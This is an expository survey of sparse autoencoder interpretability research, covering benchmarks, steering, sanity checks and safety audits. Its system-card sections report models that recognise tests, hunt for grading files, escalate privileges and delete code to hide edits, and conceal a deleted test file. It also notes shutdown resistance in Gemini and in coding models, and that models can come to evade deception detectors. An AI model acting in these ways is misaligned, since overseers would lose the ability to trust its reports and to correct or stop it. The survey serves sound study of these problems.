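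The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999 on the out-of-distribution test. The best single latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, and it was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution examples. The remaining gap with the linear probe was fairly small, and five latents were enough to close most of it. The team had predicted the opposite result.

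These SAEs may have underperformed because they had learned from general text rather than chatbot conversations. Training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. Compared with a probe trained on the original activations, it scored 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar data, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

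The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in the training data. A latent for question marks separated the two training collections very well, because only the harmless one contained questions. The team removed this and similar flaws, which presumably improved the linear probe too, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs.

Smith and colleagues couldn't say why the SAEs had performed worse. Perhaps the dictionary lacked the right latents or had learned them badly. It's also possible that "harmful intent" isn't a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have had trouble. The experiment is evidence against using current SAEs for this task, but it doesn't show whether the model has true features.

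### A hundred and thirteen datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. Nanda and Rajamanoharan also worked on this paper, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

Their main test imitates someone who, for each dataset, tries several kinds of probe, picks the one that does best on a validation set, and measures its score on fresh examples. If SAE probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the average score. With plenty of training data, an SAE probe did best on validation for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes lowered the average score slightly. The researchers then made the task harder in ways they thought would favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, put up to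 95% of the examples in one class, or randomly gave wrong labels to up to half of them. SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement in any of these conditions.

They also did worse than the baseline when the test data differed in kind from the training data. In one task, a probe had to recognise English sentences containing the phrase "living room", and a single latent scored 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, it scored 0.64, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge latent had worked in several languages, but evidently not every latent with a clear label does.

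Anthropic researchers had reported in 2024 that SAE probes had a slight advantage on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied the Anthropic approach, the share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When they switched the baseline to a probe that uses the whole text and learns which positions matter, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

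Sparse autoencoders also appeared to succeed at finding errors in data. A latent for ungrammatical text repeatedly conflicted with the labels of a well-known grammar dataset, and the latent was often right. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of the labels as wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe exposed the same problem. However, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe on the mislabelled sentences, perhaps because a probe trained on wrong labels learns their mistakes.

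Kantamneni and colleagues describe their work as one carefully tested data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They also tried eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement from older to newer designs.

### Finding and steering 500 concepts

People wanted SAEs to steer models as well as detect concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses on two open models from Google. For each of four layers, it took 500 concepts from the automatically written labels of the models' SAEs, so an SAE supposedly had a latent for every concept. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the methods that needed training used 144 examples per concept.

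To score steering, another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for containing the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which heavily penalises a low score on any of them. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give

$$\frac{3}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 + 1} = 1.5,$$

and a single 0 makes the total 0. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the question therefore earns nothing.

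| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small part of the model (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |
| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

SAEs detected concepts poorly mostly because of the labels on their latents. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to find the best latent for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionary usually contained a suitable latent that its label didn't identify. But anyone with labelled examples can get 0.942 without training an SAE, by subtracting the average activation on examples without the concept from the average on examples with it. Counting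 words does about as well as the best latent.

Better selection didn't help with steering. Steering with the difference between average activations had mostly failed in Anthropic's small trials, but with 144 examples it did better than SAEs. Both did far worse than telling the model what to write about, and a linear probe steered even worse than the SAEs, so the result counts against most ways of steering through activations. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute the low scores for SAEs and report coming close to LoRA on the same benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents.

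### What Google DeepMind decided

Smith and colleagues called their own results "disheartening", but said that these alone would not have changed their plans. They also considered Kantamneni's and Wu's findings and another group's failed attempt to use SAEs to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Any single task might have been a bad fit for SAEs, but they argued that if SAEs were a great step forward, it shouldn't have been so hard to find convincing cases where SAEs beat the baselines. The clear successes they knew of were mostly in narrow or contrived settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns.

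In March 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment", which meant research on understanding and improving SAEs. It would keep SAEs as one tool among several. The team did not think SAEs were useless or that everyone should stop working on them, and it expected them to help investigate unexplained model failures. But it had given up hope that, with a little more work, SAEs would make models easy to understand across the board. That hope had justified the field's large investment, and without it the team suspected that the field had over-invested. The team said it might return to this research if someone made significant progress on the core problems.

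### SAEs on random networks

A sparse autoencoder can lose to a linear probe even if its latents are meaningful. A sanity check tests more directly whether they are. When Bricken and colleagues ran such a check on a model with shuffled weights, many of the latents responded only to a single word or symbol.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared SAEs on trained and randomly initialised transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The usual automated scores did not distinguish the two. This is compatible with what Bricken and colleagues saw. A language model can easily describe a latent that responds to one word and predict when it will activate, so the latent scores well even if the network has learned nothing. Human readers can notice that such latents are trivial, but the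 scores don't measure this. Heap and colleagues had earlier called the paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the newer title more precisely locates the fault in the metrics.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data, where the right answer is known. They chose 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each set of activations by combining about 20 of those directions. They then trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 latents, and looked for a latent close to each true direction.

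When every direction was equally common, the TopK design, which keeps only a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none. One recovered only 3 of 3,200, although its reconstruction still explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as they seem to be in real models. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, largely the most common ones.

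An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. In the earlier example, the directions for Korean text and HTTP requests could rebuild the activations for a DNA sequence. This experiment is evidence against three of the SAE designs and against using reconstruction to measure success. It can't cast doubt on the existence of true features, because the artificial data was built to contain them.

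On a real model, Gemma-2-2B, there is no list of true features to check. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained SAEs in which one part stayed random:

- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions that the latents add to the reconstruction stay random.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the directions that decide when each latent is active stay random.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction in the decoder can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or above.

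If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than one that is not fully trained. The tests included probing with the single best latent and editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

| SAE | Variation explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
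| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE scored about 0.87 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the probing scores depend heavily on the number of latents, since a few among 73,728 will match almost any concept by chance.

The paper's summary says that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which slightly overstates how well they did. The summary uses the frozen decoder's result for probing and the soft-frozen decoder's result for editing, but no single baseline matches trained SAEs on every test. Across several models and layers, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

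The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$, so a latent can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 to a real feature, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues tested a stricter limit of 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of only about 0.31. The editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing accuracy to 0.64, so the scores do depend on what the SAE has learned, but surprisingly little. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs and not as a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right for this part of the evidence.

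### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE finds the features a model really uses, training it again should produce roughly the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on one part of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents were shared between runs. Other models, layers and SAE designs had the same problem. TopK SAEs, which did best on Korznikov's artificial data, were less reproducible than SAEs with the original sparsity penalty.

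This instability is the most direct evidence against reading a dictionary as the list of a model's true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the latents are better treated as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. Smith and colleagues likewise found it unclear whether "true concepts" exist inside a model. But instability doesn't prove that there are none, because if a model has many more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could each recover a different selection of real ones. In that case the individual latents might still match real features, but the dictionary would be incomplete.

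### Latents with gaps

The training objective itself causes another fault. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied features that form a hierarchy, such as "city" and "Paris", where the second never occurs without the first. On a text about Paris, the SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by representing both features with the "Paris" latent, so that the "city" latent fails to activate when it should.

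Suppose that the two features have directions $c$ and $p$ of length 1, at right angles, and that a text about Paris has the activations $c + p$. Let the "Paris" latent take over a share $\delta$ of the "city" direction, so that its own direction becomes $p + \delta c$, while the "city" latent drops to $1 - \delta$. The reconstruction is still perfect:

$$(1-\delta)\,c + (p + \delta c) = c + p.$$

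The penalty adds up each latent's value times the length of its direction, which gives

$$\lambda\left[(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right].$$

The penalty is $2\lambda$ with no absorption ($\delta = 0$), about $1.62\lambda$ with half absorption, and about $1.41\lambda$ with full absorption. Training therefore favours a "city" latent that is active for other cities but not for Paris. Chanin and colleagues prove more generally that increasing absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction.

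The texts that activate the latent would all be about cities, so someone who looked only at those texts would see nothing wrong. A latent for deception could similarly miss particular kinds of deception, and so would a monitor that relied on it. The argument assumes that the model has true features and shows that the sparsity penalty can distort them, so the fault lies with the training method and may be fixable. Smith and colleagues thought that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer design, had already made substantial progress on the problem.

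Latents can also fail to respond to a paraphrase of text that activates them. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an active latent stayed active after a paraphrase, mainly in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, a small older model. Common latents nearly always stayed active. For rare latents, active between 0.5% and 5% of the time, the chance of staying active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as the number of latents allowed to be active at once rose from 32 to 128, while the size of the dictionary had little effect.

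Rare latents tend to be close to the cutoff for the most active latents, so a slight change in wording can push them below it. Allowing more latents to be active improved reconstruction but made the rare ones less dependable, so a researcher tracking only reconstruction error would have seen progress. Some rare latents may represent particular wordings, and those should switch off when the text is paraphrased. Huang and colleagues also found a training method that raised the figure for rare latents by almost nine percentage points.

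### Testing the benchmarks

Since nobody knows a real model's true features, researchers compare SAE designs by proxy scores, many of which are collected in a test suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked six SAEBench tests by rerunning them on the same SAE with different random seeds, tracking their scores during SAE training, and comparing their scores with the ground truth on artificial data.

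Two of the tests failed badly. *Spurious correlation removal* trains a probe on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the researcher switches off the latents for gender. *Targeted probe perturbation* switches off the latents for one class, such as a profession, and checks whether a probe for that class loses more accuracy than probes for the others. When Chanin switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, as if training made them worse. On the artificial data, an SAE with exactly the right features scored lower on spurious correlation removal than 11 of 35 trained ones, even at the standard setting of 10 latents.

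The most reliable test, a version of Kantamneni's comparison on 113 datasets, still had trouble distinguishing SAEs of similar design. Chanin trained four variants of one design from three random starting points each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several other scores, each starting point produced a different winner. A research group that ran such a comparison once could easily have announced an improvement that came from the random starting point.

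This may help to explain why Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant gain across eight designs. It also affects how to read Korznikov's result, in which the fully trained SAE beat the frozen decoder by 0.029. Chanin estimates that two single runs of the standard one-latent probing test must differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but the test could still miss a modest real advantage.

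The faulty benchmarks give less reason to doubt the earlier comparisons that went against SAEs. Google DeepMind's study and Kantamneni's used labelled examples to compare SAE probes with other probes, so neither study required knowing a model's true features or relied on the two tests that failed. Chanin's audit most weakens claims that a new SAE design is better than the last.

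## Have sparse autoencoders been written off too far?

In most of the tests that SAEs lost, the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or produce. Kenny Peng and colleagues argue in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, that SAEs are better suited to finding relevant concepts that nobody could have named in advance. If they are right, the field has judged SAEs mainly on a task that suits them less.

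### Known and unknown concepts

A detection task takes a known concept as input, as in "does this text mention dogs?", while a discovery task has to produce the concept as output, as in "which properties of a headline make people click on it?" The answer may be a familiar concept like surprise, but it counts as unknown because the researcher didn't know beforehand that surprise predicts clicks.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to lost information. An SAE's latents are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain any information about the text that the activations lack, and they usually contain less. That would explain why SAE probes do worse when training data is plentiful. The explanation is less convincing when data is scarce, because a slightly less complete but tidier description could still help a probe learn from a few examples, though Kantamneni and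 colleagues found no such benefit.

The main evidence for discovery is a 2025 study of hypothesis generation. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, such as news headlines. They picked the latents that best predicted an outcome, such as how many people clicked on each headline, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about protests get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling, counting short phrases, or following the same steps without an SAE. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. Few early SAE papers had such strong baselines. However, the same five people wrote this study and the position paper, so an independent replication would be very useful.

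Unreliable latents can also be useful for discovery. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to a true hypothesis. Once the concept has a name, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. They need fresh data for this test, because out of 1,000 latents with no connection to clicks, about 50 would pass a 5% significance test by chance.

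Checking removes false discoveries but can't recover missed ones. A miss matters more in a safety audit than in a study of headlines, because an auditor who misses a deceptive tendency may approve a dangerous model, while a researcher who misses a concept in headlines loses one hypothesis.

### How well the distinction fits

| Task | Concept chosen in advance? | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests | Yes | Worse than a linear probe on unfamiliar data |
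| Detection on 113 datasets | Yes | No gain over other probes |
| Steering towards 500 concepts | Yes | Far worse than prompting |
| Detecting personal information | Yes | Better than the alternatives in one study, but not on English-only data |
| Generating hypotheses about texts | No | Better than four alternatives |
| Finding wrong labels in a grammar dataset | No | Successful, but an ordinary probe exposed the same problem |

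The distinction fits the largest studies but has exceptions on both sides. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a growing number of good results on known concepts, including steering with better-chosen latents and removing concepts from image generators, and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

The strength of the alternatives to SAEs may explain the pattern better. Anyone who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a probe, and probes are hard to outperform. When nobody can name the concept, there are fewer good alternatives. If this explanation is right, SAEs would lose their advantage in discovery as soon as someone found a better method for discovering concepts.

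The distinction also doesn't change the instability results. If two SAEs trained on the same data learn different latents, a researcher looking for ideas can tolerate having two lists to check, but the instability is still a problem for an inspector who wants a complete inventory of a model's concepts.

Some discoveries are relevant to how developers train and understand language models. One group applied SAEs to the human judgements that developers use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability. Another group used a close relative of SAEs to study how a model writes a rhyming couplet. A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the line that ended in that word, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. The group confirmed this by intervening on the model. Peng and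 colleagues do not describe a test of a simpler method in either case.

### Looking for a hidden goal

Safety audits are a natural use for a discovery tool, since an auditor often doesn't know what is wrong with a model. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other researchers who didn't know the goal to find it. SAEs helped uncover it.

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind admired this study but doubted that its success would carry over to a real case. The auditors received a dataset in which a small share of the documents were obviously suspicious leftovers from training. Some of their solutions therefore amounted to an elaborate way of searching documents by meaning, which doesn't require an SAE.

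### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the test report released with the model, describes an audit with no planted answer. Anthropic trained an SAE on a version of the model from partway through the later stages of training, then compared an early version with the final one to see which latents had become more active on tests of misbehaviour. Latents for fake or suspicious content, machine-generated text and writing about AI safety were among the ten largest increases on several tests, as were latents for word fragments and for colons in data files. The researchers hadn't specified any of these concepts in advance, so this was discovery in Peng's sense. The finding suggested that the model had come to represent its tests as artificial.

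Two simpler methods suggested the same thing. The model had been saying more and more often that it was in a test, which anyone could read in its answers. The team also exaggerated the difference between two models' scores for each possible next word:

$$\text{amplified score} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

If a word's score rises from 2 in the old model to 3 in the new one, setting $\alpha = 1$ adds the increase again and gives 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more frequently, and often earlier. The SAE still added information, because it showed that on one set of scenarios the latents had become more active on the prompts, before the model wrote anything.

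To see whether this recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed ten SAE latents and four difference vectors, one at a time. The difference vectors came from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a real scenario" and its fictional counterpart. Without suppression, the model never misbehaved in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. Suppressing some of these directions raised the rate to as much as 8% or 9%. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents at the same strength, and the model never misbehaved.

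In longer test conversations, two directions stood out because suppressing either one increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the latent for fake or suspicious content, and the other was the difference vector between fictional and real scenarios. So a vector made from a pair of short sentences did about as well as the best latent. The comparison is rough because the researchers set the strengths by hand and scaled only the latents to a standard length.

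In 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model without suppression, the latents predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance when the model hadn't mentioned being tested. Anthropic also found no latents for deception or secrecy among the notable changes, but called these experiments "far from airtight".

### Claude Mythos Preview

By April 2026 Anthropic was using SAEs to monitor training. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains how researchers listed worrying concepts, such as deception and cheating on tasks, and used contrasting texts to find a latent for each. They periodically sampled records of the model's training and flagged those in which a latent's peak activity reached the top 1% for a reference set. An automated Claude-based system grouped the flagged records and removed uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about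 deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

The filtering matters because the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of latents. With 50 independent latents, the chance that at least one flags a record like those in the reference set is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%.

The monitoring system revealed real problems, some of which Anthropic corrected. In one run, a latent for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for files about how its task would be graded. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files and emptied them instead, while a latent for guilt was active.

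But the researchers had chosen most of these concepts in advance, and this is the use for which Peng and colleagues would expect SAEs to be weaker. The researchers could also have computed difference vectors from the contrasting texts they used to identify the latents, and on AxBench such vectors did better than latents at detection. Anthropic doesn't report how difference vectors would have compared with latents in the monitoring system, or how many of the same episodes another AI model would have flagged just by reading the records.

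A stronger case for looking inside the model came from an early version that set out to edit files without permission. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, and made the code delete itself afterwards. The model wrote in a comment that the deletion would keep later file comparisons clean, which was plausible. But latents for strategic manipulation and concealment were active as it wrote the code. The text alone was consistent with either tidying up or hiding the edit, and the active latents made the innocent explanation less likely.

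Sparse autoencoder latents don't prove intent, because researchers have to infer what each latent means. In one episode, a model searched a program's memory for login credentials while a latent for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Strengthening that latent made the model refuse to continue. Anthropic concludes that such latents can represent both a forbidden action and the fact that it is bad. An auditor could therefore be wrong to take activity in this latent as a sign that the model was about to do something unsafe.

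Other methods sometimes did better. When Anthropic tried to explain why some kinds of bad behaviour had increased during training, it struggled to trace them to particular internal representations. In some cases an ordinary text search of the training data was enough to find examples that had reinforced the behaviour. To suppress the model's recognition of tests, the team used difference vectors rather than SAE latents.

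The SAE also missed something that a newer discovery tool, the *activation verbaliser*, apparently found. A verbaliser is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. In one run, Claude Mythos Preview deleted a test file and didn't mention this in its report. The verbaliser's descriptions referred to a grader at about 10% of the positions in the text, although Mythos Preview never wrote about grading. The SAE detected deliberate rule-breaking but nothing about a grader, perhaps because its dictionary was too small. The verbaliser's finding is uncertain, because verbalisers can invent details and the instructions had mentioned a reward for passing tests. If it is correct, the SAE failed at discovery, the kind of task it is supposed to be best at.

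### What "a valuable tool" means

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a set of informal research notes, stated that SAEs "have become a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors" in the company's models. Researchers typically first find a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly, without using the SAE. They then look for the latents that were active in it, which they can use to monitor other conversations.

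The work remains cumbersome, according to the notes, because even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, many of them about grammar or individual words. A project in Anthropic's fellowship programme therefore averaged the model's activations over a whole turn of the conversation before applying an SAE. If 50 latents were active at each of 400 positions, an ordinary SAE would give 20,000 activations to interpret, while the averaged version would give 50.

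A language model judged the averaged latents to be the more complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But they were less precise. The judge could use them to pick the right turn out of ten in 74% of cases, compared with 95% for an ordinary SAE. Both methods were SAEs, so the comparison lacked the obvious baseline of a summary written by a language model that had read the turn.

Anthropic developed many of these methods, trained the SAEs and chose which episodes to publish, and outsiders can't examine the activations of its commercial models. Its reports deserve some credit for including unfavourable details, and its continued use of SAEs is weak evidence that they help. Nanda's team provides better evidence because it has less reason to defend SAEs. After cutting back its SAE research, the team still considered SAEs a powerful tool for discovery without labels, so anyone who took the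 cutback to mean that SAEs are worthless discounted them more than the team did.

### Tasks or understanding?

In 2024, Nanda's team measured its progress on SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active latents. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for anything else. The team learned more from testing SAEs on practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

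The team now grounds each project in a *proxy task*, an objective test on today's models that tracks a goal relevant to safety, and tries the simplest methods first. In one project, the team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they told it that shutdown took priority over the maths, it always complied. They did not need to examine its activations. Other researchers found that some coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown after this clarification.

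The best argument for this approach is that researchers easily fool themselves, and testing a method on a task can reveal when they have. The task can be a practical application, or it can be predicting how a particular change inside a model will alter its answers, as long as the prediction could turn out to be wrong.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal of fully understanding how neural networks work. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a small and possibly misleading clue, whereas a debugger can reveal several mistaken assumptions at once. Understanding should also remain useful for longer, because developers who know *why* a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

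Gao agrees that researchers need feedback but thinks they can measure understanding itself. They could write explanations of a model's features, use these to predict its activations, and replace the real activations with the predicted ones. If the explanations were complete, the model would work as well as before. He also points to progress on circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. A well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen components with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, but the comparison is less direct because the team uses models trained from scratch to be easier to interpret.

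One reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because AI systems contain too much detail about the world for a person to grasp. If the goal is only better partial explanations, it is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic goal. Another reader defended the ambitious goal on the grounds that practical warning signals may stop working once developers rely on them. For example, if developers keep only the models that pass a deception detector, they may select models that evade it. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause of the deception.

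A critic of the pragmatic approach worried that it would steer people away from major discoveries. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and might never have developed them if they had needed results on a practical task within a few years. Nanda's team accepts that this might be true and thinks some of the field should follow its curiosity. But it expects that too many researchers already do, because such work is attractive. The Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit team works in a more exploratory way and uses objective tasks mainly to check its findings at the end.

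This does little to restore the reputation of SAEs. Gao's argument relies mostly on other methods, and he says every existing interpretability technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures. SAEs do even worse by the ambitious standard than they do on practical tasks.

### A fair trial for audits

Neither system card describes an audit that compared auditors who had an SAE with auditors who lacked one but had otherwise equal resources. A trial could do this by giving several groups the same models to audit. The first group could prompt the models, read their answers and search their training data. The second could also analyse activations with probes and difference vectors, and the third would have all of these tools plus an SAE. A fourth might have an activation verbaliser in place of the SAE.

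The groups should have equal budgets. If training and labelling an SAE costs as much as 300 hours of an auditor's time, and the SAE is used in ten audits, the second group should get 30 extra hours per audit. Some models should have no planted flaw, so that false alarms can be counted too, and the data should contain no training documents that give a flaw away. Auditors would have to confirm any suspected flaw by checking the model's behaviour, since a suspicious latent alone could be misleading.

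The main obstacle is the number of audits required. If the second group finds the flaw in 50% of cases and the third in 70%, each group needs more than 90 independent audits for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Human teams could hardly run a trial this large with a new model for each audit, because models with planted flaws take so long to build. AI agents could audit each model repeatedly, although repeated audits of one model provide less information than audits of different models.

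Developers could add a test that uses naturally occurring flaws. When a serious problem comes to light after a model's release, they could give the pre-release version to groups of auditors who haven't heard about the problem and see which group finds it.

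## How do chosen examples and missing baselines enlarge a result?

Comparing two groups of auditors with the same budget, only one of which has a sparse autoencoder (SAE), would show how much the SAE adds. The first papers on a new method seldom include such a strict comparison, and readers tend to credit the method with any improvement they see. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) criticised several habits that encourage this. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* lists them as presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify where an improvement came from, using mathematics to impress, and choosing words with misleading connotations.

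Plain PCA achieved most of CCS's gain using the same contrast pairs, without the new loss.

Lipton and Steinhardt agreed that the field corrects such problems itself, but said it does so through recurring debate about standards. That debate continues in 2026, when *pAI/MSc*, a paper on research in machine-learning theory, cites both a commentary on their work and a 2024 study that attributes overoptimism about machine learning in fluid dynamics to weak baselines and reporting biases.

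### The ten strongest examples

Researchers often try to find out what a neuron represents by reading the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tried this on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of particular songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking things out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who used only one of these datasets would have had a clear and convincing answer about what the neuron represents.

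The missing comparisons were other datasets and random directions. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed two annotators the top ten sentences for each of 25 neurons and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron lists, 82% of the random-direction lists and 14% of the random sets. A pattern in a neuron's top ten sentences was therefore no evidence that the neuron had a special role.

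Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be close to each other and have something in common. The annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One found a pattern in just over half of the lists, while another found 40 patterns in 25 lists.

A made-up unit that is active on 100,000 sentences shows how much a top ten can hide.

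| Kind of sentence | Number | Activation | Share of the unit's total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about songs | 50 | 9 | 0.3% |
| Sentences with dates | 20,000 | 3 | 42.7% |
| Other sentences | 79,950 | 1 | 56.9% |

The top ten sentences are all questions about songs, so a researcher would probably label the unit "songs". That label is wrong for 99,950 of the 100,000 sentences. On a dataset without songs, the top ten would all contain dates, and the same researcher would label the unit "dates". Ten random sentences would include about two with dates but would have only a 0.5% chance of including one about a song. The best approach is therefore to sample at several levels of activity, as Bricken and colleagues did with their SAE latents.

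Some neurons did carry information that held up across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend on any one dataset, but only 1.9% showed it on all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The study covered mainly the last layer of one model, and the researchers looked at earlier layers only informally.

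To guard against the illusion, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses a mixed collection of texts so that each neuron's top examples come from at least two kinds of source, though it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur. In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues used a control similar to the random directions and found that SAEs with random parts scored surprisingly close to fully trained ones.

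### Steering that works on average

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed a model's output by adding a vector to its activations. They recorded the activations for "Love" and for "Hate", subtracted one from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was processing a different prompt:

$$h' = h + c\,(h_{\text{Love}} - h_{\text{Hate}}).$$

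The model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector it wrote "you are so beautiful". A vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. Turner and colleagues speculated that later methods might offer something like a general "be helpful" vector.

They had selected the printed examples, and they disclosed how. For each vector they generated three pairs of completions, steered and unsteered, and printed the most compelling pair. They left out one of twelve vectors because its completions were unimpressive, and they listed others that had failed. If a vector produces a striking result 30% of the time, the best of three will be striking

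$$1 - 0.7^3 \approx 66\%$$

of the time. Readers who noticed the disclosure could correct for this, but the example about love is much easier to remember than the selection policy.

The measured results don't depend on chosen examples. In a revised version of the paper, LLaMA-3 with steering continued 67% of negative film reviews in a positive tone, up from 42%, though its text was somewhat less fluent. This is an average effect, so the vector may have had no effect, or the opposite effect, on some reviews.

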